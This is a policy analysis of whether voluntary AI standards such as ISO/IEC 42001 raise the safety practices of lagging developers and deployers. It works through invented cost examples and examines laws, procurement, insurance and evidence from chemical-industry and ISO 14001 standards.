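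A gap analysis compares each requirement with what an organisation does now. The two organisations here and their costs are invented, and an assessor should replace the costs with local figures. Each cost is the number of people times the days each works, at five days a week, times a daily rate of $1,000 for lab staff or $600 for hospital staff. Those rates equal yearly employment costs of $220,000 and $132,000 per person, divided by 220 working days. The totals cover the first year and exclude the certifier's fee, which depends on the length of the audit.

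The lab has 40 staff. It sells access to a hosted chatbot and releases the weights of the underlying model for anyone to download.

| Requirement | Before | What must change | Cost and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (42001, clause 4.3) | Nothing written | Write down which products and teams the system covers | $5,000 (1 person, 1 week) |
| Risk criteria and assessment (42001, 6.1.1 and 6.1.2) | Researchers discussed misuse at one meeting and kept no notes | Set criteria, assess the model against them and keep the record | $30,000 (2 people, 3 weeks) |
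| Impact assessment (42001, 6.1.4) | A paragraph on limitations on the download page | Assess foreseeable misuse and who could suffer from it | $15,000 (1 person, 3 weeks) |
| Internal audit (42001, 9.2) | None | Bring in someone who did not do the work | $10,000 (1 contractor, 2 weeks) |
| Security assessment before release (ETSI, 5.2.5-1) | Tests of capability only | Test the model and its software for security flaws | $25,000 (1 person, 5 weeks) |
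| Hashes, data records and vulnerability policy (ETSI, 5.2.4 and 5.2.2-4) | None | Publish hashes and a policy, and trace the sources of training data | $25,000 (1 person, 5 weeks) |

The total is $110,000, or half a year of one employee's time, which is 1.25% of the lab's $8.8 million staff costs. The hashes would immediately benefit people who downloaded the model. The risk assessment could matter far more, but its effect is much less certain. Suppose it shows that the new model gives more help with cyberattacks than the last one did. The lab can still publish the weights and conform if its criterion, like the similar one in DeepSeek's policy, is that a release must be no more dangerous than the models already available for download. After publication, the lab can't recall or patch the copies. ETSI requires security updates only "where possible", with contingency plans where a developer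 can't provide them.

The lab could also do less work by limiting the scope of its management system to the hosted chatbot. It could then get a certificate for that and release its weights exactly as before. An auditor might question why the weight release was left out, but the standard lets the lab set the scope.

The hospital group is buying a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency.

| Requirement | Before | What must change | Cost and basis |
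|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory (ETSI, 5.2.1-1) | Each hospital lists its software but does not mark what uses AI | Keep one list of AI systems and what they connect to | $9,000 (1 person, 3 weeks) |
| Policy and responsibility (42001, 5.2 and 5.3) | The emergency department chose the tool and nobody oversees it | Issue a policy and assign responsibility | $3,000 (1 person, 1 week) |
| Impact assessment (42001, 6.1.4) | Staff read the supplier's brochure | Assess effects on the group's own patients | $18,000 (2 people, 3 weeks) |
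| Testing before use (ETSI, 5.2.5-2 and 5.2.3-3) | A demonstration by the supplier | Test the system and re-run evaluations of the model | $24,000 (2 people, 4 weeks) |
| Logs (ETSI, 5.4.2-1) | Only the supplier has them | Record system and user actions | $12,000 (1 person, 4 weeks) |
| Supplier check (ETSI, 5.1.2-7) | A general purchasing form | Investigate the supplier's AI security | $6,000 (1 person, 2 weeks) |
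| Internal audit (42001, 9.2) | Auditors cover finance and hygiene | Add the AI management system to their programme | $6,000 (1 person, 2 weeks) |

This comes to $78,000 for 130 days of work. The group initially knows less than the lab does about the systems it runs, but it also has less reason to resist what it learns, because a tool's errors about patients lead to complaints and lawsuits against the group.

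The most valuable change would be for hospitals to test the tool on their own patients' past records, but neither the ETSI standard nor ISO/IEC 42001 clearly requires this. ETSI's testing provisions are part of a security standard, and the hospital group could arguably meet them by checking the tool's security and repeating the supplier's own evaluations. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 must take the local context into account, which is a good reason to use local records, but the clause doesn't mention such a test. A careful hospital would run one anyway, but a careless one would do so only if the requirement were explicit.

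### Why the same text is slack for the leaders

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows that a leading developer can already be doing more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The standard calls for risk criteria, and OpenAI has three tiers of capability for each of several dangers. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021.

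OpenAI evaluates models against these tiers before deployment. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. It commits not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds what it considers acceptable. It also maintains a plan for safety incidents. The framework lists ISO 42001 among its influences and describes a security programme aligned with ISO 27001. Certification would probably add some paperwork for OpenAI but change few of its decisions about models.

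OpenAI describes itself in the framework and decides what counts as acceptable. It also wrote the framework to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so those legal duties explain more of it than any consensus standard does.

Internal audit may be an exception, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires it and most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored got zero for it. The standard could therefore change practices even at large developers, including some near the frontier. Anthropic already uses the standard, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Most of the standard's requirements concern governance, where SaferAI found that the typical developer had most to gain from copying its peers.

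### What the standards leave out

None of the three standards sets a level of tolerable risk. None requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. None lists conditions under which a company must not release a model. A company could adopt all three and still have nothing that corresponds to OpenAI's tiers.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard written to support the AI Act, goes somewhat further. It has whole clauses on test plans, real-world testing and evaluating the remaining risk. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it focuses more on harm to people than on problems for the company. Yet it too requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft went out for comment in May 2026 and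 may change before its planned publication in March 2027.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can't set thresholds, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose a general standard that defines the methods and records, with a profile for each sector that sets the thresholds. A profile for clinical tools could take a general reliability test and add the minimum share of sick patients that a triage model must identify. This would help the hypothetical hospital group much more than ISO/IEC 42001 alone.

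Bisconti and Galisai's argument is convincing for deployers but less so for dangerous capabilities. Help with building a weapon is just as unacceptable from a model sold to shops as from one sold to banks. They also say that methods for evaluating AI are immature, which better explains the missing threshold for these capabilities. Models can give different answers to the same question, and independent laboratories need to get similar results from a test before a standard can rely on it.

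### Whether a process requirement can make anyone safer

ISO/IEC 42001 contains process requirements rather than performance requirements, which set results that a product must achieve. A process requirement mainly makes companies more likely to find serious defects, because it makes them look. Even if they are no more likely to act on each defect they find, they should deal with more defects overall, as long as they act on some. A performance requirement can also make companies more likely to act, because a company that follows it can't sell a product that falls short.

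In another invented example, 20 hospital groups have triage tools that are unreliable for their own patients. Without a standard, each has a 10% chance of noticing before the tool goes into use and an 80% chance of acting if it does, so on average 1.6 of them deal with the problem. If a process requirement raises the chance of noticing to 60%, the average rises to 9.6. If a minimum accuracy requirement also makes every hospital group that notices the problem act on it, the average rises to 12. Most of the gain comes from the process requirement, because the hospitals already wanted a tool that works and were likely to act once they noticed a problem.

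Now suppose 20 labs have models with a dangerous capability, and only 10% would act on discovering it, because acting means withholding the product that pays their staff. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 60% raises the expected number of labs that act from 0.2 to 1.2. If they all also respected a release limit, the number would rise to 12. The process requirement achieves little here because most labs that discovered the capability would release the model anyway.

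The sum treats *d* and *f* as separate, but in practice a process can change both. A manager who has to sign for the remaining risk has a reason to think harder first, because the signature may come up later in court. The process can also fail to raise *d* at all if staff fill in the forms without looking for anything. The best evidence on which of these happens more often comes from older management-system standards in other industries.

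Drafters also have options between the two extremes. When nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could require staged release, in which a company widens access gradually while monitoring for early signs of harm. A standard could also require a lab to write down, before it tests a model, which results would stop the release. The lab would still choose the limit, but changing it after seeing the results would be harder. For a model with downloadable weights, the limit would have to apply before the first download, since staged release stops working once the weights are public. Clauses like these would require much more of the labs in the example than ISO/IEC 42001 does, which would give them more reason not to adopt the standard.

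## Why companies that lag would adopt a voluntary standard

Stricter clauses make a standard less attractive to a reluctant company, so the pressure to adopt it has to come from outside, through a law that refers to the standard, a customer or insurer that asks for it, the risk of a lawsuit, or a trade rule.

### How widely companies use AI standards

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using bias in large language models as a case study. They deliberately chose people with different interests: members of the formal standards bodies, members of rival groups, and people in companies and governments who would have to use the standards. The interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards, except that some companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001.

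Companies that lag may not adopt a voluntary standard, partly because AI products, unlike Wi-Fi devices, work without one. Another reason is the number of competing documents. Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons, along with government AI safety institutes, publish guidance and tests faster than ISO can, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. A company can pick whichever document requires the least change.

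ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Roberts and Ziosi consider the quicker routes still slow for AI, and easier for companies to capture because drafts get less scrutiny. Bringing in more people has also slowed the work, since newcomers sometimes reopen questions that a committee had almost settled. One interviewee thought a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Small and medium-sized companies are among the groups that can rarely afford to take part for that long, so the companies whose practice a standard is meant to raise have little say in writing it. Some large technology companies, by contrast, place experts on several national committees, each of which has a vote.

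Roberts and Ziosi advise the formal standards bodies to concentrate on well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems and write process and management standards for them, while faster-moving groups supply the detailed technical tests. They decided against replacing the formal bodies altogether, as happened with internet standards. Companies had to agree on internet standards for their networks to connect, but they have much less reason to agree on safety. The formal bodies already have ties to governments and certifiers, who can press companies to adopt safety standards.

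This advice fits the floor-raising case well, but the study can't show how many companies would adopt a standard, because its interviews only record what well-placed people believed by 2025 about one area of AI. Roberts and Ziosi also note that no public dataset shows who adopts which standard. An assessor therefore can't check whether the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are mostly laggards or companies that were already careful.

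### Counting only the companies that change

Even a complete list of certificates would overstate a standard's effect, because companies that already follow a practice spend the least to get certified. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 labs already test their models for dangerous capabilities. A large customer starts asking for a certificate, and 25 of those 30 labs get one. Of the other 70, five start testing in order to qualify, and ten find a certifier who passes them on paperwork alone. Only five of the 40 certified labs have changed what they do.

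A source of pressure is useful only if it reaches companies that wouldn't have acted anyway. To check this, an assessor can ask certified companies what they changed to prepare for the audit and when they began each practice. Comparing similar companies gives better evidence. If labs that sell to a customer that demands testing start to test, while similar labs that don't sell to it carry on as before, the customer's demand probably made the difference.

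### European law and its late standards

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. The list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage, so the supplier of the hospital group's triage tool would be covered. The duties apply to companies of any size, including foreign firms that sell in the EU.

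Providers can comply without a harmonised standard by interpreting the law themselves, with help from books or lawyers, but authorities and courts then don't presume that they comply (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg 2023, updated July 2025). The presumption that comes with using a standard is most valuable to small companies that can't afford their own legal analysis, so harmonised standards are the most promising way to reach laggards that sell high-risk products.

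However, CEN and CENELEC are very late in delivering the standards, which the European Commission requested in May 2023 and wanted by the end of April 2025. The risk management standard is now due in March 2027, so it will have taken about twice as long as planned. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures that let them publish a standard straight after a successful public enquiry, without the usual formal vote. This saves months but removes the stage at which national bodies can reject the revised text.

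The EU also postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. The Commission had proposed that most of them start by December 2027, and that those for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers start by August 2028. The delay gives providers time to use the standards, but it also leaves a provider with no interest in safety little legal reason to start work in December 2026.

Late standards may also be incomplete. Pouget and colleagues describe how a working group can settle a dispute by leaving out the controversial material. By May 2025, observers expected the first batch to cover only part of the law's requirements. The Commission can fill such a gap with its own "common specifications", but it had shown no sign of doing so by July 2025.

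### The EU code for general-purpose models

The requested standards don't cover the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Those developers have a code of practice instead, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code isn't a consensus standard, since no standards body ran the procedure, but it similarly gives developers that follow it a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties whether or not they sign, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

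The Commission's August 2025 list of the code's signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. The code therefore attracted two of the developers with the lowest safety scores, Mistral and xAI, but not DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether signing the code changed what Mistral does. Mistral still had no published safety framework in June 2026, but the code mainly requires developers of the most capable models to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and it requires publication only in some circumstances. Mistral may therefore have improved in ways that only the AI Office is in a position to check.

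### What the American state laws require

Three American states have laws on frontier AI, and each mentions standards. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same clause but requires the description to be "in detail". Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares it with the other two laws.

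| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Standards | Describe the approach to incorporating them | Describe this in detail | Describe how the framework incorporates them |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

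None of the clauses names a standard or requires a developer to adopt one. A developer could perhaps satisfy California's clause by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and preferred its own methods. But all three laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a large developer that writes a standard into its framework has to follow it. This gives the standard some legal force over companies that choose it, but also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales.

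The size thresholds matter more than the wording. The standards clauses apply only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold. That number grows as developers train larger models, but the revenue threshold will still exclude small labs.

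A common estimate of the computing used in training is six times the number of parameters active at a time, multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the threshold. Its developer would have no duties under the three states' laws. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but it does not need a framework. A hospital or bank that only uses someone else's model has no duties under these laws.

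California's legislators deliberately exempted smaller companies. They wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The laws therefore encourage standards at companies that don't need to improve for the floor-raising case to hold, and leave out most of the lagging companies that do. Meta is an exception because it is large enough to be covered but has safety scores well below the leaders'.

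Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports a worry that companies will deliberately avoid the thresholds by training models just below the computing limit or arranging their business to stay under the revenue limit. It also expects covered companies to apply the same safety practices in every state, which would extend California's influence across the country.

Several parts of this arrangement could change. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking account of widely accepted national and international standards, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make in implementing the law. New York's law creates an office that can make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York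 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office might eventually specify what a detailed account of standards must contain.

The federal government could also override state AI laws. A presidential order directs agencies to challenge those that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the New York and California laws possible prime targets. A draft House bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The privacy group EPIC was still contesting such moves in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A company deciding whether to spend money on a standard can't be sure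 the state laws will last.

### Customers who ask for a certificate

A large customer can get companies to adopt a standard that no law requires them to follow. Roberts and Ziosi describe the "New Walmart Effect", in which a dominant buyer demands certification and changes how its suppliers behave, including those outside the jurisdiction of the buyer's government. A factory that sells 40% of its output to one retailer can hardly refuse such a demand. If running two production lines costs more than running one, the factory will follow the standard for its other customers too.

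AI has fewer buyers with the power to demand certification. The same model may serve banks, schools and game studios, so no single customer accounts for much of a developer's revenue. Customers also have few alternatives because a few suppliers dominate the market. If a hospital group insists on a certificate, a leading developer can easily refuse and offer the product as it is.

The 40-person lab from the gap analysis would spend $110,000 in its first year on meeting the requirements, before the certifier's fee. If each business customer brings in $30,000 a year in profit, losing one over a missing certificate would cost the lab less than complying, but losing four would cost $120,000, which is more than the $110,000. Many small buyers can therefore have the same effect as one large buyer if they ask for the same thing. If one wants ISO/IEC 42001, another its own questionnaire and a third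 a set of benchmark scores, the lab may decide that it's not worth meeting any of these requests.

Governments are the buyers most likely to require a standard of their suppliers, as a retailer might, because they buy AI for many kinds of work and can put the same requirement in every contract. The US Department of Defense has long used standards this way for other purchases. An assessor can search published tenders to see how many require the AI standard, and whether bidders must already conform or only promise to. But these requirements affect only companies that want to sell to governments.

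Certifiers are preparing for more demand. In October 2026 the British standards body BSI launched schemes covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). These schemes make certification easier to get, but they aren't evidence that laggards are seeking it. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that a certificate for a model would stay meaningful for long, because developers keep changing their models. They thought certifying the organisation might work better, which favours management-system standards.

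### What the Appia Foundation adds

The Appia Foundation aims to get buyers to ask for the same evidence. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced it in June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. Its members will write free, public specifications that supplement ISO/IEC standards by turning them into criteria an assessor can check. The specifications will have two layers, one containing requirements and guidance and the other helping people carry out assessments.

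The specifications will come in modules, so a company needs to assess only the parts relevant to its role. If a model developer shows that its model meets the relevant module, companies that build on the model can reuse that evidence. Suppose 50 hospital groups buy the same triage tool and each would spend $6,000 investigating the supplier's security, for a total of $300,000. If the supplier instead pays $60,000 for one assessment and each group spends $1,000 reading it, the total falls to $110,000. Cheaper evidence should lead more hospitals to ask for it. They would still have to test the tool on their own patients' records, because the supplier's evidence can't show how well the tool works for those patients.

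This is close to the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommended, in which formal bodies write the general standards and a faster group supplies the technical detail. It also shows that some leading developers are taking more interest. The interviewees had described OpenAI as largely absent from the formal process, but OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the ISO/IEC committee on AI among the groups the company takes part in.

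Appia has yet to show that it can reach laggards. None of the six developers with the lowest scores in the Future of Life Institute's July index was a founding member. According to Nemko Digital, a founding member that sells AI assessments, members write the specifications in working groups that any member can join. Developers will therefore help write the criteria by which others judge them, which is a reason to compare the published modules with what those developers already did. If the modules require nothing new, Appia could still help deployers, but it would put no pressure on the developers who wrote them.

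### Insurers and courts

An insurer has a financial reason to want careful customers. Suppose the hospital group has a 2% chance each year of a $3 million claim over its triage tool. The expected cost is $60,000 a year, and if following a standard halves the risk, the insurer saves $30,000 a year. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the hospital group wouldn't recover the $78,000 first-year cost of complying until the third year. A discount of this size could persuade a group already considering the standard, but probably not one with no interest in it.

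Insurers also need evidence that the standard reduces claims. Armilla AI, an AI insurance company, joined Appia for this reason. Its chief executive argues that AI systems are easier to insure when assessors can judge them against credible, shared criteria. Armilla hopes the market will work this way, and would profit if it did.

Insurance gives labs much less incentive to prevent catastrophes, because insurers cap what they pay. If a lab's policy pays at most $20 million, the premium doesn't reflect damage above that. The state laws define a catastrophic risk partly as one that could cause more than $1 billion in property damage, so the premium would reflect at most 2% of such a loss. The lab might also not buy a policy at all.

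Negligence law puts pressure on companies because courts may make them pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. A published standard helps an injured person show that a precaution was known and practical. A company can't defend itself just by showing that others were careless too. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugboat companies supplied radios.

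This pressure affects a lagging company that has money, operates where the victim can sue, and caused a harm that the victim can trace to it. A hospital group easily meets all three conditions, but a developer whose model helped a stranger plan an attack might meet only the first. Victims would have to rely on ordinary law, because New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws don't give them a new right to sue.

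Legislators could also weaken the pressure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements would count as having met those conditions. A bill like this gives companies a strong reason to adopt the documents it refers to, but weakens their reason to do more than those documents require.

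### Trade rules

World Trade Organization rules put pressure on governments, and they affect companies only when a government writes a technical rule. Pouget and colleagues note that the European bodies try to build on ISO/IEC standards partly because of these trade rules. But the rules have exceptions, and Roberts and Ziosi report that European officials found some ISO/IEC standards inadequate for the AI Act. A company that adopts the international standard may therefore still need to do more to sell in Europe. Where a government has no rules on AI safety, the trade agreement doesn't require it to make any.

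### A developer that none of this was built for

The hardest case for the floor-raising argument is a foreign developer that lets anyone download its model's weights for free and has no customers who ask for certificates. Suppose it has $40 million in revenue, all from customers in its own country, which has no AI safety law. It trained its model with the 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations calculated earlier.

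| Source of pressure | How it applies | Likely effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws | The developer is below both size thresholds | None |
| EU harmonised standards | They apply to a company that builds a high-risk product on the model | None directly |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The model is large enough for the strictest duties if the developer offers it in the EU | A legal duty that is hard to enforce |
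| Customers | People download the weights without negotiating a contract | None |
| Insurance | The developer has no policy covering harm by strangers | None |
| Lawsuits | A victim must trace the harm to the model and sue abroad | Very small |
| Trade rules | The developer's government has no technical rule to align | None |

European law comes closest. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which is a tenth of the threshold the American states use. Releasing the weights for free doesn't exempt such a model from the strictest duties. The Commission can fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But collecting a fine from a company with no staff, property or sales in Europe would be difficult, and ordering it to withdraw the model wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

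Customers might later give the developer a reason to adopt the standard. If the developer wants to sell to European companies, a supplier building a triage tool on its model will need to know how the developer trained and tested it. The supplier might choose a better-documented model, and the developer would lose a customer. But because the weights are free, the supplier might instead do the missing tests itself, and the developer would lose nothing.

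Sites that host downloadable models and the developer's own government have more influence over such a developer. A hosting site could refuse to list a model without a security assessment and a summary of its safety tests. The developer could still publish the weights elsewhere, but fewer people would find them. The government could go further and write the standard into national law, which would apply to every release, including the free ones. Persuading a hosting site or the government to require the standard would probably do more to get this developer to follow it than improving the standard's text.

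## The record of chemical and environmental standards

Even when a customer or a government gets a company to adopt a standard, the company may change little about how it operates. AI standards are too new to show how often this happens, but some older standards have a long record. Researchers have studied two of them especially closely: Responsible Care, a code of conduct for the American chemical industry, and ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, both require a company to set up a process but let it choose its own targets. Their effects are unusually easy to measure because American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year since 1987.

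### A code without penalties

The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care code after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. From October 1989 every member had to adopt the code. Its six parts and more than 100 practices resemble a management-system standard, though it isn't a consensus standard because it came from a trade association.

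The part on pollution required members to keep reducing their waste without specifying by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

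People who favoured self-regulation thought the code could work without penalties. They expected laggards to feel embarrassed in front of their peers at the association's meetings and to learn from companies that had already found cheap ways to cut pollution. Sceptics expected laggards to join for the sake of their reputation and do little. Once every company displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to pick out the careless ones, and after an accident a member can argue that it followed accepted practice. Symbolic adoption benefits a company only while outsiders can't see what the company does.

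*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a simple check of whether members followed the code. The code required them to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, phoned 192 member plants with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, just 25% of the plants were willing and able to share the information. An assessor could test compliance with an AI standard the same way, by asking companies that claim to follow it for a document it requires them to publish.

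To find out whether members polluted less, King and Lenox gathered data on the toxic releases of 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release that year. A plant's relative emissions were its weighted emissions minus this normal amount, and they counted the plant as improving if that difference fell the following year.

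Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to adopt the code, as were larger and better-known companies. The code therefore reached laggards, but members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and progress sped up after 1990, though not among members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, it raised the floor mostly among companies that hadn't adopted it.

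### How the choice to join distorts the results

Companies choose whether to join, so comparing members with non-members introduces selection bias, which can mislead in either direction. Better companies may join because the code costs them little, or worse ones may join to deflect scrutiny. Two invented cases, with figures for yearly cuts in pollution, show how much this matters.

| Who joins | Members' cut without the code | Members' cut with the code | Non-members' cut | Apparent effect of the code | True effect |
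|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies already planning big cuts | 10% | 10% | 4% | 6 points better | None |
| Companies with old equipment that is hard to clean up | 2% | 4% | 6% | 2 points worse | 2 points better |

King and Lenox dealt with this partly by comparing each plant or company with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between members and non-members, such as a more hazardous product. The members' slower progress was then no longer statistically significant. But the comparison relies only on companies that joined or left, and there were few of these, since membership rose only from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code hadn't helped than that it had done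 harm.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join the trade association that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, pressure from local officials on a company's plant in New Jersey can make joining more attractive to the company. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Other companies had belonged to the association before its code existed, so the code came with their membership.

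A factor like this, which affects pollution only by affecting membership, is called an instrument. Researchers get closer to a fair comparison by using only the differences in membership that such factors explain. The method fails if the factor affects pollution in some other way, for example if engineers in New Jersey invent a cheap way to cut emissions and share it with Louisiana.

Their final estimate, from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The plants were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equals losing nearly four years of progress. Its size is uncertain, because an earlier draft that covered fewer plants found no statistically significant change on average. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have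 watched members less closely, or that companies may have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up.

The code seems to have done more for the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. A trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think, whereas a fishing community that agrees to catch less can judge its success by the number of fish.

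### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution didn't

The same two economists got a very different result for safety. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

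In the raw figures, member plants had more accidents than other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* list 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. The large estimated benefit comes from a model in which member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the code, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Members did run larger and more polluting plants, but a model alone is weak evidence for a difference that large.

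Their instrument was how much of a company's pollution fell under strict rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut those emissions anyway could join at little extra cost, and the equipment for cutting them does little to prevent explosions or falls. This reasoning is plausible, but the study covered only 304 accidents and the result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if the code had no effect, chance would still produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. When they matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of about 29%. Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

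Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to what companies gained to explain why membership might have prevented accidents without reducing pollution. Fewer accidents meant lower insurance and legal costs, and workers had an interest in their own safety. Managers could also improve safety a lot by paying attention, and the code made them do so, since chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and faced questions from their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often required expensive new equipment, and companies might gain nothing from it because the law didn't limit some of the chemicals. Managers may also have taken the code's safety sections more seriously because it was a response to Bhopal.

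Hospital groups, which gain from fixing an unreliable triage tool, differ in the same way from labs that would have to hold back a profitable model. Judging by this record, an AI management standard is more likely to change what the hospital groups do than what the labs do.

Even the safety benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members' plants and other plants. The code may have helped only in its early years, or other companies may have caught up.

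### What ISO 14001 cost and what it changed

ISO 14001 is a consensus standard first published in 1996, and companies must pass an outside audit to be certified. According to *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* in Issues in Science and Technology, the standard requires a company to have a system for working towards legal compliance and improvement, but it doesn't require the company to achieve either.

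*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, by Potoski and Prakash, puts the initial cost of the system and audit at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant in about 2000, with further costs every year. The standard still spread quickly. By 2001 more than 36,000 sites worldwide had a certificate, and Ford had begun requiring its suppliers to get one. In the United States the number grew from 639 in 1999 to 6,071 in 2013, by which time China had more than 100,000.

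Potoski and Prakash examined the legal records of 3,709 American plants, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. For each plant they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as breaking air pollution rules. They estimated that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

As in the accident study, most of the effect comes from the statistical adjustments. Potoski and Prakash report that certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. (They also give 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.5% for uncertified plants, since those make up 96% of the sample.) To allow for selection, they first modelled which plants would seek a certificate, using emissions in 1995 and 1996 among other data. They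 assumed that those emissions didn't otherwise affect whether a plant later broke the rules. American air pollution law supports this assumption because it mostly regulates equipment and reporting rather than the amount a plant emits, but a plant that emits more may also have more equipment that can break down.

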